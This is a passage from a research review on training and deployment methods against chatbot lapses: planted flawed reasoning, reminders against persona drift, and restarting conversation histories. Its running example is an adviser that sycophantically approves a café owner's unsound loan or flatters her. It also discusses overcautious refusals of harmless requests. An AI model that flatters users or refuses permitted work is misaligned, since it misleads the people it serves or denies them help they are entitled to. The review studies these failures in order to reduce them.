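Later studies plant flawed reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a model's reasoning with text from another model, using unsafe text for harmful requests and overcautious text for harmless ones. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good final answers, training only on the tokens after the planted text. Compared with the same training without planted text, the method improved safety by 12.3% on average for openly harmful requests and 21.0% for disguised ones, and reduced needless refusals. The benefits extended to tests with no planted reasoning. *Towards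 Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version that also rewards the reasoning itself.

Planting both kinds of error would also suit training for candour, because an adviser can err by scolding as well as by conceding. But Peng and colleagues' method is partly on-policy, because the model writes its own continuations.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, cut a model's failed solutions to mathematics problems in half, had the same model continue from the first half, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. This didn't require an author or a stronger model to write the recoveries. After training on 6,000 of these examples, with the first half masked, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the problems in the AIME 2025 competition, compared with 34.7% after training on the same number of solutions that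 were correct throughout. The difference may not be due to recovery alone, because the first set contains only problems that the model had failed at least once, which are probably harder. The method also needs an answer key, and there isn't one for candour.

In these experiments, the lapse never comes in an earlier turn that the user has already reacted to. This matters for methods that act within a reply. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes one from earlier work, in which the model learns to produce a marker that deletes the reply so far and starts again. This could remove a concession before the owner saw it, but not one she had already read. However, a new turn may itself make recovery easier, because it begins with the tokens that open every assistant reply. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), inserting those tokens into the middle of a harmful reply reveals the model's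 own recognition of the harm.

### Reminders

Like activation capping, reminders leave the trained model unchanged, but they don't require access to its activations. They address the way an instruction loses influence over a long conversation, so a developer who has trained for candour without an instruction would have to write one to use them.

Leins and colleagues tested reminders on models playing a student with ADHD, varying the reminders' timing and content. Every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54. A fixed schedule gave the student a reminder after messages 8, 16 and 24. An adaptive schedule gave one only when the total had moved by about 4.3 points from its value at message 4.

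| Reminder | Timing | Score at message 4 | Score at message 28 | Reduction in later decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | Adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | Adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Note on specific behaviours | Adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

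The last column covers only the decline after message 8, when reminders could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, the notes reduced the median fall by about two thirds, from 21.0 points to 6.9.

Adaptive timing had no clear overall advantage over the fixed schedule, and it used more reminders, typically four or five per conversation instead of three. An adaptive reminder can appear only after the model has drifted, whereas a fixed one can come earlier. Each reminder was visible for only one reply, and its effect seems to have been brief. With fixed timing, scores fell by about 5 points over stretches without a reminder and barely changed over stretches with one, although the stretches without one include the steep decline at the start.

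Another model wrote the notes by comparing each symptom's current rating with its rating at message 4. The same questionnaire then measured the result, so the notes may have improved the score more than the character. The notes also preserve whatever character the model showed at message 4, so if the café adviser was already too timid by then, such notes would keep it timid.

Before adding reminders, a developer should check that the original instruction still reaches the model. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a personal assistant named Paul that began to treat Paul as someone else. The software supplied Paul's description only at the start of a session. In tests where automated status checks came before the user's message, 37 of 40 sessions failed when later turns lacked the description, and none of 20 failed when later turns included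 it. Failures were no more common after 15 checks than after one, which is evidence against compounding error.

Restoring the description fixed all 10 sessions in which Fraile Navarro tried it. An objection from the user restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions. Even when agents seemed to have recovered, the appearance could be misleading. In a follow-up test, only one of 18 such agents still spoke as Paul when asked who was there.

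Keeping a description of the character in the prompt may be enough by itself. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played story characters with explicit personas, and the typical run showed no decline over a whole story. However, the researchers had excluded characters whose persona wasn't evident in a preliminary check (17% to 34% of them, depending on the model), so the result partly reflects selection.

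### Shortening or restarting the history

Instead of training the model on longer histories, a developer can make the input it receives after deployment more like its single-turn training examples. In the adviser's case, a program could start a new conversation with one message containing the owner's plan, the figures for both cafés and her latest question. This removes the multi-turn format and the model's earlier replies, though the owner may be just as insistent.

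In the two-state model with $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.05$, restarting every 10 turns would reduce the expected number of lapses in 50 turns from 5.8 to 2.3, assuming each restart returns the model fully to character. If the model that conceded also writes the opening message of the new conversation, it might describe the loan as sound.

Chatbots can often reply just as well without much of the conversation history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* compared replies based on full histories from real conversations with replies based on shortened ones. Summarizing each of the assistant's earlier replies in one sentence, or keeping only the latest exchange, often led to equally good replies with about an eighth of the text. Keeping only the user's messages made replies modestly worse, and deleting the whole history made them much worse.

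These comparisons measured quality, and a shortened history can still contain a lapse. A summary saying that the adviser had approved the loan would give the model much the same information as the original concession. Deleting the concession would prevent the adviser from withdrawing it.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, measured what a restart costs when the assistant has misunderstood the user. Their method, Loci, gives each earlier interpretation $i$ a score

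$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\left[1-\ell_i(x)\right],$$

where $x$ is something the user might want and $b(x)$ is its probability after the user has rejected a proposal. $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if the interpretation allows $x$ and 0 if it rules $x$ out. Suppose a traveller probably wants an evening flight, with probability 0.7, but the assistant has ruled out all evening flights. That interpretation scores 0.7. Loci removes interpretations with high scores, asks the user about those with middling scores and keeps the rest.

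In a guessing game with free-form questions, the assistant needed 41.8 more exchanges on average after a restart and 8.1 after selective repair. When it was collecting simple requirements, such as the price and area of a hotel, the gap was much smaller (3.17 exchanges after a restart and 2.63 after repair) because it could easily ask for them again. The café owner's case probably lies between the two, since she can quickly repeat her sales figures but not the reasons from 40 turns of conversation.

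The choice of what to remove should not be left to the assistant. In the guessing game, using Loci's scores to locate the assistant's misunderstandings reduced the number of exchanges by 41%. Recovery took longer when the assistant's own model was used to locate them.

### Guesses that go out of date

Whoever writes a planted lapse has to guess how the model will go wrong. Laskey and colleagues call this kind of problem "chicken and egg", because the right disturbances depend on the errors of the trained policy, which doesn't exist yet. Their method, DART, estimates those errors from an early policy and updates the estimate as training proceeds.

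Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, showed how such a guess becomes outdated. An expert program corrected a simulated robot arm over five rounds, and the researchers added copies of its corrections that began slightly off course and led back. The noise level set how far off course the copies began, in multiples of the arm's typical step.

| Noise level | Success after round 1 | Success after round 5 |
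|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 82.7% | 89.2% |
| 8 | 83.9% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Estimated from the policy's own errors | 82.0% | 89.3% |

A noise level of 16 helped in the first round but did harm by the fifth, probably because the improved policy no longer strayed so far.

Planted concessions could become outdated in the same way. An early version of the café adviser might approve the loan outright. After training on recoveries from that, it might instead praise the owner's determination and leave out the losses, a lapse unlike any of the planted ones. A fixed reminder or a rule for trimming the history can also miss the new lapse if its author planned only for open approval. The planted lapses don't have to match the model's own exactly, since Peng and colleagues' planted errors came from another model and still helped on prompts without planted errors. But the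 author should read perhaps 50 of the current model's lapses before writing each new batch. At a lapse rate of about 7% per turn, about 35 conversations of 20 turns would supply them.
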